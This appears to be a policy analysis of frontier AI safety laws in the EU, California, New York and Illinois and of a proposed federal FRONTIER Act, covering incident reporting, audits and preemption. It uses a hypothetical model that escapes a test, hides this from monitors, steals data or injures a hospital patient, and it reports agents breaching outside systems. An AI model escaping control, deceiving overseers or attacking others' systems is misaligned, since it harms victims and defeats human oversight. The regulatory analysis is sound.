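The European Union and California already have binding laws for frontier AI developers, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. A new president could revoke the June order but not these laws. But the state laws generally require a report only after a model has hurt somebody or caused enormous damage, so they probably wouldn't require one for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

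### The EU's duties for the most powerful models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without the national laws that delayed NIS2. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A company that offers such a model in Europe must:

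- evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains the four duties in more detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that rejects the code still has all four duties and must prove some other way that it meets them.

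These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model or have outside experts test it, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Three similar state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, secure their model weights and respond to incidents. This makes a company's own promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious lawyers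 a reason to keep them vague.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds annual independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports.

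| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation | 10²⁶ calculations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Close to California's | Same as California's |
| Main duty | Evaluate models and reduce their risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same from 2028, with a yearly audit |
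| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The Commission | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Outside auditors from 2028; the state emergency agency and attorney general receive reports |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties, with a separate cap for later violations |

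### One break-in under each law

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model whose developer took part in the June order's review, escapes from a test on 15 July 2027, more than three months before its release. In one version, it copies customer data from a software company. In the other, it disables equipment at a hospital and a patient is injured.

| | Software company's data copied | Hospital patient injured |
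|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| California | No report | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| New York | Probably no report | To the new state office within 72 hours |
| Illinois | No report | To the state emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours |

The EU's law probably doesn't apply in either case because it generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market. If the developer had been testing a model it already sold in Europe, it might have had to report. The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

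The state laws cover internal tests, but they set a high threshold for harm. California and Illinois define a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report harm from such a risk, but they must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if somebody is killed or injured.

Under one category, which requires no injury, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If Heron hid its escape from the developer's monitors, the developer might have to report even the data theft. Tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt. The test behind the Hugging Face breach measured hacking, so it might not have been exempt, but it is also unclear whether the agents' conduct met the category's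 definition.

The deadlines depend on when the developer learns of the incident. California's 15 days start on discovery, and Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's governor described that state's 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). OpenAI did not discover its agents' June breach of the Australian portal until August, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have made it discover the breach sooner.

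The reporting rules in California and Illinois don't require the developer to tell the victim. Both states also keep incident reports out of public records, so the software company might never learn that its data was taken or who took it.

### Lowering the bar for reports

A better rule would require a report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer without permission. There are few frontier developers, so the rule should not overwhelm officials with minor reports, which is the usual objection. If six developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the number California alleges at OpenAI, officials would receive 480 reports, a tiny fraction of what CISA expects from infrastructure operators.

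The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, comes close to such a rule. It counts any "loss of control" as a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, so a developer could argue that an agent it had told to hack was still under control when it chose the wrong target.

### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January, and the Commission's powers are only four months old. The most prominent case is California's November lawsuit against OpenAI. The state alleges 80 incidents, but few of them may have met SB 53's high bar for harm, so OpenAI may not have had to report them all.

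If California proved a violation of SB 53, the fine would be at most $1 million, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The lawsuit may matter more because it can force OpenAI to hand over internal records.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so this protection would do little for employees who report concerns to them.

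### Auditors who work for the developer

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

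These rules are stronger than those for vendors under the Common Criteria, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one next year. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said lawmakers there were considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest. Illinois could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer.

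The auditor also has a narrow task. It checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules and the developer's own framework, so a developer that carefully follows a weak framework could pass.

There may also be too few auditors. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added annual audits to SB 53, delayed until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel as Fiefia that lawmakers first need to decide what an audit should measure. That is a reasonable objection to licensing auditors immediately, but Illinois has given itself until 2028, and auditors could start with simple questions, such as whether a test environment was really disconnected from the internet.

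### Old thresholds and small regulators

Any threshold based on computing power will become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. A model trained with 10²⁵ calculations in 2028 might be more dangerous than one trained with 10²⁶ in 2025. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't lower them to cover smaller models if those became more dangerous. The EU's power to designate models is a better solution.

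The duties will probably go out of date more slowly. Developers write their own frameworks under the state laws and must review them every year, so a framework can cover a new danger without a new statute.

State regulators are small and new to the subject. California sends incident reports to an office that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. That office can pass a report to experts, but it could hardly judge a developer's claim that its safeguards work. Illinois relies on paid auditors for that expertise, while New York is creating a specialized office. Illinois will also charge large developers a fee to file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state could use the money to help pay for specialists.

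### A federal bill with power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further than any of the state laws. It would treat a company as a large developer if the company had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. A startup that had earned $100 million and spent $3 billion would qualify, though California would not treat it as large.

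Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization. The organization would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, not just whether they had followed their own framework. It could lose its license if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient fix. The risk of losing its license gives the organization a reason to be strict, even though the developer pays it.

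The standard it would apply is less convincing. Under it, safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. But the benefits and the risk would fall largely on different people, and nobody can reliably estimate either.

Under the proposed law described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, and disobeying an order could cost it $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. Such a law would have given Anthropic a clearer way to challenge the government in June, although Commerce might still have claimed that its export controls served a different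 purpose.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Court review would be a useful check on political misuse, but it could be slow when an AI agent is already attacking other companies. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making its models hard to suspend.

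### Whether federal rules should replace state laws

Both the July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would preempt, or override, some state laws. Technology companies want a single national standard. Schruers's group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group also estimates, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue if companies adopt AI faster.

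The count covers AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, who face three similar safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three amount to a de facto national standard. A developer can satisfy every state's reporting deadline by meeting the shortest one. California and Illinois will also accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, though Illinois will do so only if those rules include audits. New York has a similar option for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

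In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration has since tried to limit those laws without a new statute. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate to oppose Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which then failed in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

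In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission took the position, in a proposed policy statement, that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has the better argument on frontier safety, because a president cannot repeal a state law by order and the June order imposes no duties on developers that a state's reporting rule could contradict. Lawsuits can still put pressure on states, however. Colorado weakened its law before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

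SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the federal government could override parts of the law for some companies without an act of Congress.

Congress could preempt state laws directly. A House draft from June would have frozen some of them for three years, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected. The July bill went further in one respect, since its summary gave no end date. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep laws that are more protective than federal law. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November and that Trahan might proceed without him.

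A federal floor would leave states free to respond to new dangers but could produce years of litigation over which state rules are more protective. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only after an injury, while federal law allowed 15 days but covered every escape. The state's deadline would be stricter, but its definition of a reportable incident would be narrower. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by requiring that each duty be compared separately, so that the shorter deadline and the broader definition both applied.

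In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass by January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. On 1 December, Fiefia said he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group, did not expect a president to sign one in that time.
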